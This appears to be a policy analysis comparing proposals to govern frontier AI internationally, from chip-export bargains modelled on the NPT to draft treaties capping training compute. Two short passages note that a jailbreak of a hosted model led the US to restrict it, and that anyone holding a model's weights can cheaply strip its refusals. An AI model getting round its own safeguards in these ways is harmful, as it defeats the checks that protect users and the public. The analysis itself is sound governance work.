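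Under Chips for Peace, the state would apply for membership. It would have to make a similar promise to regulate frontier AI and also help keep advanced computing from non-members. If China remained outside, a Chinese company would probably be unable to rent enough of the new data centre to train a frontier model. The state might also have to pay into the benefit-sharing programmes, since O'Keefe puts that duty on the countries that would gain most from frontier AI. O'Keefe wants the agreement to be open to most states that accept its terms, but the state might still be refused, because the Gulf monarchies are not democracies and he has not settled whether members must be.

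The United Arab Emirates has obtained US approval for advanced chips without passing an AI law. Its leading AI company, G42, announced a plan in February 2026 to verify the location, physical control and authorised use of its American chips. These promises resemble the first three stages of Belfield's plan, but they do not include testing for dangerous capabilities in models trained on the chips. The United States had the kind of leverage that Belfield describes, and G42's public assurances were mainly about keeping the chips secure.

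### Smuggling and rival supply chains

Belfield admits that his agreement would encourage people to smuggle chips, find training methods that need fewer of them, and build their own supply chains. He replies that existing export controls already create these incentives. He also thought that smuggling was relatively small in 2024, and that a state trying to make its own advanced chips was years if not decades from succeeding.

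His judgement about smuggling looks weaker now. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, cites extensive smuggling as evidence that buyers easily get around the controls. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), part of the difficulty is that the controls assume governments can check who is using a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted buyers from renting the same computing power, but don't give them the means to do any of this.

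The agreement could reduce smuggling or increase it. It would bar any state without approved rules from buying chips in large quantities, including some that can buy freely today, which would bring smugglers new customers. But it would also offer those states a legal route to the chips, and a state that could qualify without too much difficulty would have little reason to smuggle. The effect would depend largely on how demanding the safeguards were and whether applicants trusted the agency to judge them fairly.

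A rival supply chain would do more damage, because a state that failed certification could buy elsewhere. O'Keefe says that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside the agreement. A member could also leave and start selling chips on its own terms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that shared export controls on chips are difficult to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

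Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes that governments supplement chip export controls by setting compute thresholds, verifying who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and restricting what users may do with the models. Evading all of these controls would be harder than evading one. O'Keefe's plan already extends beyond chips to cloud computing and model weights. But governments would have to keep each added set of rules consistent across borders, and Chatham House expects evasion where national rules leave gaps.

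### China and the risk of new Cold War blocs

Belfield also expects friction with China, but he argues that the existing controls cut it off from advanced chips entirely, while his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. This argument is weaker now that the United States allows Nvidia to export the H200, a less powerful chip, to China (The National, 2026). China can therefore buy some capable chips without adopting any safety rules in return.

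Other parts of Belfield's paper also weaken the answer. He thinks the international agency would probably consist of US allies and exclude China, and it is hard to see how China could earn approval from an agency it could not join. Later he writes that the agreement would "continue and deepen" a situation in which US adversaries cannot compete at the frontier, and an agreement with that purpose would give China no real way back.

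*Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, by Hatz and a co-author, warns that restricting chips could repeat the divisions of the Cold War and perhaps provoke an AI arms race. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme helped to create the IAEA, but according to the paper it also hardened Cold War divisions and in some cases sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. RAND's *AI for Peace* (2019) reports that India and Pakistan used technology from the programme in their early weapons work, but concludes that the programme made the world safer by preparing the way for inspections.

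O'Keefe's own comparisons give some support to the warning. He writes that Chips for Peace could at first look much like COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. He also presents benefit-sharing as an alternative to China's development programmes. Both superpowers supported the NPT. Belfield and O'Keefe borrow its link between supply and safeguards, but the founding members they propose would all come from one side of the main rivalry.

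Blocs are already forming without either agreement. In January 2026 the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica, a US-led economic security initiative whose members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. So Belfield can fairly say that rejecting his plan would not prevent a division. But if the same countries also controlled safety certification, China would have the same reason to reject that certification as to reject a US-led forum, and safety rules depend on China's cooperation more than chip controls do.

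Hatz and her co-author prefer "if-then commitments", which work much like the conditional pause that Scholefield and colleagues proposed, with the dangerous capabilities defined in advance. Rival powers could join without first agreeing on who may buy chips. But a reluctant state would have less reason to join, because it would not get chips in return. The commitments also rely on the same immature safety tests.

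The Harvard JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, which supports Chips for Peace, instead proposes inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they do not fully share American values. That description fits China better than any other country. O'Keefe accepts that an agreement may one day have to include China. But if members wait until China can make its own advanced chips, they can no longer offer it chips in exchange for following safety rules.

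## What would the leading AI states owe in return?

Belfield concedes that his agreement is open to a common complaint about the NPT, that it unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. The complaint would carry less weight if the leading AI states accepted duties of their own. Between them, the proposals would have these states regulate their developers, protect model weights from theft, share AI's benefits, admit inspectors, and limit or stop their own advance. But neither of the plans that offer chips in exchange for safety rules would make the leading states slow down.

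### What the proposals ask of leaders

Both chip plans make domestic AI regulation a condition of membership, for the leading states as well as the states that buy chips. O'Keefe words this as a firm commitment, while Belfield leaves much of the detail, such as advance approval of training runs, for governments to add later.

Protecting model weights matters most to states that have given up training frontier models, because a stolen copy could end up with a hostile neighbour. O'Keefe would impose security standards on everyone who holds such models. Belfield expects requirements to tighten as models improve. By his account, no company in 2024 met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Because the leading states would lose part of their advantage if someone stole their weights, their promise to guard them is easy to believe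 but not much of a concession.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, states that gain most from frontier AI "would be obligated to contribute" to programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South, but he does not say how much. Belfield makes sharing one of the agency's tasks, and *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would build it into the governance of a joint international project. Actual pledges have been small. The United States promised $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries, according to GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, while Belfield expects the largest data centre of 2030 to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He also reports a French proposal for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in poorer countries. Other states could check whether a country had contributed the required percentage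 if the treaty defined what the percentage was based on.

Both plans would subject the leading AI states to more inspection than the NPT requires of the nuclear-weapon states. O'Keefe's inspections and peer reviews would cover every member. Belfield would begin with remote monitoring, before any visits to data centres. He expects companies to worry about their secrets, as the American pharmaceutical industry did in the 1990s when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Belfield would therefore limit visits to the largest clusters, where inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips.

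Neither plan requires a leading state to stop building frontier AI. Belfield even proposes that the United States and its allies build it together, in partnership with companies. The draft treaties against superintelligence would impose a binding duty to stop. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out what "each Party shall" do, so its bans would apply equally to all parties, which is the strongest form of reciprocity.

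### Help that a defector cannot keep

O'Keefe lists several kinds of help that recipient states could choose from. He thinks these states should lead in saying what would attract them, partly because some people in the Global South feel that the IAEA's assistance programmes fell short of their promises. If a recipient broke the agreement, a supplier could take back much more of some kinds of help than of others.

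| Benefit | What the supplier can withdraw | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised access to a model | The account, at once | Results it has already obtained |
| Adapting a model to local needs | A model on the supplier's servers | Any weights it has received |
| Dedicated computing capacity | Capacity in another country | Chips on its own soil, unless the supplier can switch them off |
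| Training | Future courses | The skills |
| Cash | Future payments | Money already paid |

These differences create O'Keefe's dilemma, which is that help must be generous but of little use to a defector. The benefits that most increase a country's independence are generally the hardest to take back. Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarising the GovAI report, write that sharing chips, data and expertise would help more countries develop their own AI but could spread dangerous capabilities. They describe sharing access to finished models as more practical, but say it can leave the recipient dependent on the supplier.

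The supplier might also break the agreement. GovAI warns that a frontier state could go back on its promises, leaving countries that had planned around the help more vulnerable than if they had never been offered it. A hospital system built around a foreign model would be in this position if the supplier cut off access. Making a benefit easier to withdraw protects the supplier if the recipient cheats, but leaves the recipient more exposed if the supplier does. O'Keefe's dilemma covers only cheating by the recipient. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question what recourse other states would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke its agreements.

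Sharing could also affect the race between leading states. GovAI notes that a country that expects a share of the gains has less to fear from coming second, and so less reason to take risks to come first. But in some models of competition, if the shared technology narrows the gap, a country that had considered the race hopeless may decide to enter it. This suggests that it is safer to give a rival money and finished services than the means of training AI models.

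Some benefits avoid much of the dilemma because a defector could do little harm with them. GovAI's examples include AI for defending computer networks and detecting disease outbreaks, and it notes that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds benefits that need not involve AI, such as American military protection. A security guarantee is valuable, can be withdrawn, and cannot be used to train a model. Such guarantees helped persuade American allies to forgo nuclear weapons, but they would appeal much less to a country joining mainly for economic reasons.

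### What Atoms for Peace gave away

Nuclear suppliers faced the same dilemma in the 1950s and chose to share generously. Nephew and Bowen (2025), in *Updating the ‘Atoms for Peace’ bargain for the new nuclear age*, note that the IAEA's founding statute put far more emphasis on spreading nuclear technology than on controlling it. They agree with Hatz and her co-author that the early, rapid spread of technology contributed to proliferation. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, nuclear trade, and especially Atoms for Peace, sped up the growth of enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can produce fuel for a bomb.

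Suppliers later found it very hard to narrow the offer. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed ending transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt the proposal. The United States then sought the same result through its own cooperation agreements. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 to renounce both processes in return for American nuclear technology, and Taiwan later accepted similar terms. Nephew and Bowen single out these two agreements as exceptions. Other buyers could turn to Russia or China, which offered more generous financing and fewer conditions.

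An AI treaty should settle at the start which benefits it excludes. The nearest equivalent to a uranium enrichment plant is probably a large cluster of chips and people who know how to train a frontier model on it. Access to a finished model is closer to a delivery of reactor fuel. The parallel is imperfect because a country can use a capable model to help train its own engineers or write its own training software, whereas reactor fuel doesn't help a country learn to build an enrichment plant.

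### A disarmament clause that inspectors could check

Article VI of the NPT not only lacks a deadline but also fails to say which state should disarm first. China argues that Russia and the United States must make the first cuts because they have the largest arsenals, and the Arms Control Association reports that Beijing has long used this argument to justify avoiding serious arms control. The same problem has appeared in AI. When asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes his answer as evidence that any deal depends on each side being able to check on the other.

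A promise to negotiate in good faith is almost impossible to check, because a government can attend every meeting and still intend to concede nothing. An AI treaty would instead have to commit the leading states to a specific result, with a numerical limit, a single date that applied to all of them, and a source of evidence. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a model for the limit, which it sets in FLOP and proposes to verify by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them.

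The evidence has to come from monitoring while the chips are running. As AI Frontiers explains, computations leave no physical traces, so an inspector who arrives after a forbidden training run may find nothing wrong. Nuclear inspectors can also schedule their visits by estimating a state's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough uranium for one weapon. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for AI. A clause that met these requirements might read:

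> From 1 January 2029, each party shall prevent its government and companies from carrying out any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and shall let inspectors continuously monitor every data centre able to carry out such a run. The parties shall halve this limit every year unless they vote to keep it.

The figures are placeholders. Like Article VI, the clause would formally bind every party, but only states with large numbers of chips could break it, so the burden would fall on the leaders. The limit falls each year because better training methods would otherwise let models keep improving. Halving it might still be too slow, and the clause would not reveal undeclared data centres.

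Like Article VI, it also lacks a penalty. The treaty could release the other parties from their pledges if a leading state broke the limit. That would be fair, but it would permit several more dangerous projects in response to one.

### Can a leader bind itself?

Hatz and her co-author doubt that a leader in a race can make promises like these believable. Intense competition rewards speed, which makes it hard for a leading country or company to commit credibly to safety or use its lead to reduce risk. They suggest that if-then commitments, which stop development only when tests find an agreed danger, could help.

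A leading state could sign such a commitment without giving up much at first. Keeping it would be harder once the state's newest model crossed the agreed threshold, because stopping would mean giving up a real advantage. There is little experience to draw on. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) reports that discussion had so far mostly concerned voluntary commitments by companies, only three of which had published relatively detailed versions.

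Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give a more developed reply. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their question is about the use of AI, but a promise to limit development or share benefits would face much the same obstacles. Any of these promises would have to hold after AI had made the United States far stronger, when other countries might no longer be able to punish a breach. It would also have to hold if a new government took office or the existing one changed its mind.

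Some familiar ways of showing good faith fail this test. Spending a great deal of money up front would not prove that a government was sincere, because one that planned to cheat would gladly spend the same amount, since it would have even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

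Patell and Guest find more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. The United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country over which it had little control and keep using them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Chips suit this purpose better than money because the United States would eventually want its money back and could wait for the refund before cheating. It could leave the chips abroad indefinitely, since it would still be able to use them.

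The deposit has to be very large. It deters cheating only if its value, multiplied by the chance that the host would act, exceeds what the United States expects to gain from cheating. If the chance were one in two, the chips would have to be worth more than twice the gain. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a deposit large enough to matter to a country with powerful AI might be politically impossible today, and that such a country might take its chips back by force. The host could respond by destroying them as soon as it detected a breach.

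In a benefit-sharing treaty, a third country that both sides trusted would be a better host for the chips than the recipients, if one could be found. Hosting the chips would leave recipients with something valuable if the help stopped, but it would also raise O'Keefe's dilemma, because a recipient could seize them when the supplier had done nothing wrong.

Patell and Guest also consider building AI systems that would refuse to help attack other countries. Rivals would need to know that the refusals worked and that no other, secret system existed. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove refusals of this kind, so a system that passed a check one day might no longer refuse the next.

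The paper's most persuasive point is that rivals do not need complete certainty. If China doubts that AI will ever give the United States overwhelming power, or expects to catch up later, modest, temporary reassurance could be enough. This point is less helpful for promises to smaller countries. In the paper, the United States holds back because it fears that a rival might start a war to stop it, and a poor country waiting for subsidised AI poses no such threat. Its best protection would be a benefit that the United States could not withdraw on its own.

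### Shared computing under joint control

Gomes proposes something close to this, though for a different reason. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models can itself undermine safety. If people cannot get a model legally and have no supervised alternative, some will turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or suppliers with looser rules, and fewer people will be able to see what they are doing. Poorer countries have the strongest reason to look elsewhere, because only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the graphics processors needed for AI, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance.

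Some evidence suggests that restrictions push activity out of sight. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. This shows that people evade restrictions, but not how much dangerous activity the restrictions prevented. Employees evading an office rule are also a poor guide to what governments would do. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that pushing activity out of sight may cancel the benefit where no supervised alternative exists.

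The alternative is to supervise the computing instead of withholding the model. New chips would produce signed records of large training runs, the most capable models would run only on registered machines, and the hardware would report at regular intervals. A machine that missed a report would lose some capability but would not shut down at once. Regional bodies such as the African Union could check the records, so that the countries using the system would also help run it. A state that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem under closer monitoring. For serious or repeated violations, it could lose access to the "governed compute pools", the computing capacity under these rules.

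The pools could also offer some protection against a cheating supplier. Gomes would require several parties to approve slowing chips down or revoking their licences, so that no single government could act alone. A recipient could lose access for breaking the rules, but not for quarrelling with Washington. At least in theory, this comes closer to resolving O'Keefe's dilemma than anything on his own list.

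Older chips would stay outside the system for years, and models already downloaded would still run on ordinary hardware. Gomes also acknowledges that even allied countries might avoid chips that somebody else could switch off. Joint control would cover only the chips already in the pool. Countries would keep their own export controls, so the United States could still refuse to supply the next generation of chips.

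## What happened when governments sorted countries into tiers of access?

In January 2025 the United States issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups by how many advanced AI chips each could buy. The rule is the closest any government has come to the trade of chips for good behaviour that Belfield and O'Keefe propose. The United States dropped it before companies had to comply. Even so, the rule, the policies that followed it and a rival offer from China provide some evidence on whether countries will accept restraint in exchange for access to AI.

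### The diffusion rule

Eighteen close allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, could buy chips without restriction. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, remained barred. About 120 countries fell in between, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). Their limits depended on who was buying and what the buyer had promised, as the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explain.

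| Buyer in the middle group | Limit, in advanced chips | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One company placing small orders | About 1,700 a year | No licence needed |
| All ordinary buyers in one country | 50,000 from 2025 to 2027 | Licences |
| The same, if the government signs an agreement | 100,000 | Policy on export controls, technology security and clean energy in line with Washington's |
| A company with national trusted status | 320,000 over two years | Strict security standards |
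| A trusted company based in the US or a close ally | 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing in any one country | The same standards, and most of a US company's chips stay at home |

The rule offered much more to companies than to governments. A government that signed an agreement gained access to 50,000 more chips, while a company that met demanding security requirements could buy 320,000, none of which counted towards the national cap. The requirements listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) include checks on a company's owners, staff and suppliers, and the US government's strictest ordinary standard for cloud security.

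None of these conditions required a country to test models for dangerous capabilities or promise not to train such models. The rule restrained the middle group by denying it the largest data centres. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, attributes this to a worry that AI companies would move to wherever power was cheap and subsidies generous, including places that were neither reliably aligned with the United States nor beyond Beijing's reach. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but left companies free to publish open weights.

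Several partners, including India and Israel, objected to being placed in the middle group. The top group also omitted Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The Carnegie Endowment criticised the rule for describing how a government could raise its cap but not how its country could join the top group. The NPT also closes its group of recognised nuclear-weapon states to new members, but it promised negotiations on disarmament, while the diffusion rule contained no comparable promise.

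The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule imposed burdensome requirements and harmed diplomatic relations by "downgrading" dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Because the withdrawal came before the compliance date, nobody knows how many governments would have signed agreements to double their caps. The episode shows how quickly a supplier can withdraw an offer. A government that had started rewriting its export laws in January to earn more chips would have lost that opportunity in May.

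### Deals with individual countries

The administration promised a replacement but did not produce one for a year and a half. In the meantime it negotiated with individual governments and promoted sales, inviting comments on an American AI Exports Program in the Federal Register (2025).

The Carnegie Endowment had warned against relying on such deals. A government could trade chips for many things besides AI safety, including lower tariffs, higher military spending or a partner's withdrawal of its investments from China, and with so many aims it might accept a poor deal. Carnegie gave the example of a country getting cutting-edge chips in return for buying more American soybeans. Negotiating with dozens of countries at once would also overwhelm the officials responsible. The Biden administration had needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and never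 reached a broader agreement with the Emirati government.

The United Arab Emirates has since gained from bargaining. G42 won approval with its security assurances, and the United States relaxed its chip controls for the country after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline carried by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Controlling access to chips seems to give Washington influence over a government that badly wants them. So far Washington has used that influence to get better security for the chips and, perhaps, help in a war. It has not asked for limits on what the Emirates may train, so it is unclear whether they would have agreed to any.

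The replacement came on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule and required licences for chip sales to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

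Tiers have therefore returned, though without national caps or a published way for countries to earn better treatment. The Carnegie Endowment had predicted something like this in 2025, arguing that smugglers would keep moving to new countries and that Washington would tire of chasing them one at a time. The new rule exempts American companies operating in the five countries from the licence requirement, provided the exporter reports the sale. An American company can therefore install chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company must apply for one to get the same chips. The country gets the benefits while the hardware stays under foreign control, as under Article V of the NPT.

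### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

The diffusion rule mainly covered chips, but in 2026 the United States also cut off access to finished models. An executive order in June set up government reviews of up to 30 days before a frontier model's release. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts the episode and argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

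The US government's immediate measure was to ban foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). A report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the ban. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had run no formal tests, had set no threshold for what counted as too dangerous, and was using export law for a purpose it was not designed for.

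Two weeks later OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. By August officials had reportedly completed a framework for such reviews but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

The June ban confirmed that a supplier can withdraw access to a hosted model almost at once, which makes such access attractive as a reward. But a threat to withdraw access changes a country's behaviour only if the country knows how to keep it. Foreign customers lost Fable 5 because of a flaw in an American product, and no government abroad could have kept its access by regulating AI better. GovAI's fear that a frontier state might let down the countries relying on it came true for 19 days.

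Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing* warned that such restrictions could hand foreign sales to Chinese developers. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, wrote in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that China might seem the more stable and predictable partner after the sudden changes in US policy.

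### China's rival offer

China has built an organisation around that appeal. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa. Vietnam, Iran and other countries signed within weeks. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November, when there were 38 founding members, China became the first to approve the agreement. The organisation is not yet fully operating.

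WAICO's stated aims include wider access to AI technology, common technical standards and support for open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). WAICO also promises to promote safe AI, but its listed functions do not include inspections or limits on what members train. President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

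The help announced so far is modest. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, new cooperation centres, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*, from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. If the training places were split evenly among only WAICO's other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. Blablová thinks the organisation mostly brings together work China was already doing with individual countries. The larger offer is China's open-weight models, which anyone can download whether or not their country has joined WAICO.

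China may become more selective about what it shares. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover restricted models that companies deploy overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. If that means officials must approve a restricted model before its developer publishes the weights, Beijing could block the open release of China's best models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance.

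A supplier can demand less when its customers have another supplier to turn to. Suppose a country values American AI at 10 on some scale and Chinese AI at 7. If only the American offer exists, the country should accept any conditions whose drawbacks it rates below 10. If it can also get Chinese AI without conditions, it should accept American conditions only if it rates their drawbacks below 3. Other nuclear suppliers ran into this problem when Russia and China offered reactors on easier terms.

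The example assumes that a country must choose one supplier, but many do not. Indonesia's decision to join WAICO fits its long-standing policy of working with several major powers, according to ANTARA (2026). A country that downloads a Chinese model also still needs chips to run it, so free Chinese models could increase demand for American chips. China's offer therefore weakens American leverage over models much more than over chips, as long as China cannot export large numbers of competitive chips. On the day it abandoned the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department also tried to discourage that trade by warning companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips.

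Joining the American camp has not guaranteed easy access either. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* notes that Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group. Yet Singapore is on November's list of countries that need licences, alongside WAICO's founders Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil. The stated reason for the list was the risk that chips would be diverted. Whether or not that concern is justified, a government choosing between the two camps would conclude from the list that siding with Washington does little to improve its access.

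In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) want the United States to deny advanced technology to China and its allies as broadly as it can, rather than offer benefits in exchange for restraint. They expect China to cheat on any agreement. Denial has the advantage of not depending on trust in China, but it gives China no reason to make its own models safer and cannot take back the models that Chinese companies have already published.

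In all these cases, a supplier alone set the terms and could change them. The United States did not offer to limit its own frontier training in return for other countries' cooperation, and no international body judged who had earned access. Governments joined the NPT partly because inspections reassured them about their neighbours, and an export licence provides no such reassurance. The diffusion rule's failure is therefore weak evidence against the Secure Chips Agreement, in which an international agency would write the conditions. It is stronger evidence against that plan's reliance on the United States, which kept its own offer open for only four months.

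### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

If both suppliers attached the same safety conditions to their technology, a country could not use one's offer to get looser conditions from the other. The United States and China are far from agreeing on such conditions. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These would help the two governments talk in a crisis but do not limit what either may build.

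Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two sides described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Even if both governments keep to it, the agreement covers only the military use of AI, and each could still train any model it liked.

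Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact, which is still only a proposal, could in principle commit them to the same duties.

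Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain may therefore ask other countries to accept independent checks before it has passed its own AI law.

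## What do the draft treaties against superintelligence require?

Several people outside government have gone further than the US, China and the UK and drafted treaties that set a numerical limit on training compute for every member. Two of the most detailed are a global compute cap Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023 and an agreement MIRI first published in 2025.

### The 2023 compute cap

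*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft treaty of fourteen articles. The draft draws on the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and another 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Its central rule is closest to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all its members.

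Each state would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, by civilians and by its own armed forces. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as outside audits and protection against theft. The 10²¹ FLOP that Scholefield and colleagues give as the draft's threshold is where regulation starts, not the ban. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they need.

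Read literally, the ban on possession and use would cover models that companies had already released. By mid-2025, according to MIRI, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many had open weights, so governments would have to track down an unknown number of copies. The draft's definition of FLOP, by contrast, is too narrow. It counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, which chips process faster, so a company could argue that little of its training run counted.

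Under the draft, governments would report where they had large concentrations of chips. The treaty's main institution would be an agency to check these reports, but governments would only promise to negotiate in good faith about creating it. They would make similar promises about sharing AI's benefits and preventing an AI arms race, and the wording on the arms race is close to Article VI of the NPT.

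The treaty would also require each state to test an emergency plan for halting a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model. The parties would review the limits every year in Geneva. The treaty would enter into force once two countries had ratified it, so it could take effect without the United States or China.

The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* also calls for limits that fall over time and an international commission to monitor compliance. It proposes a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and would give countries access to models with capabilities kept within safe limits, to reduce their incentive to race.

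### What MIRI took from the NPT

MIRI's draft treaty has two main versions. The first accompanied the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. MIRI published the second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that November and has since revised it. Both versions have fifteen articles, numbered the same way and covering almost the same subjects.

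Article I of MIRI's draft treaty forbids parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone in their territory do so. This ban is more like Article II of the NPT, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, than Article I of the NPT, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) names as the model. Unlike the NPT's Article II, it applies to every party.

MIRI also considered the NPT's wording too weak. A state can promise not to help others build a weapon and still stand by while they build one, and MIRI believes a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal. Its draft would therefore require parties to "assist, or not impede" reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the agreement from building one. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, which would give other countries a reason to join.

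The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so MIRI proposes that the parties treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, whether a party had violated the agreement would usually depend on these numerical limits.

### The limits on training

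| Type of training | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

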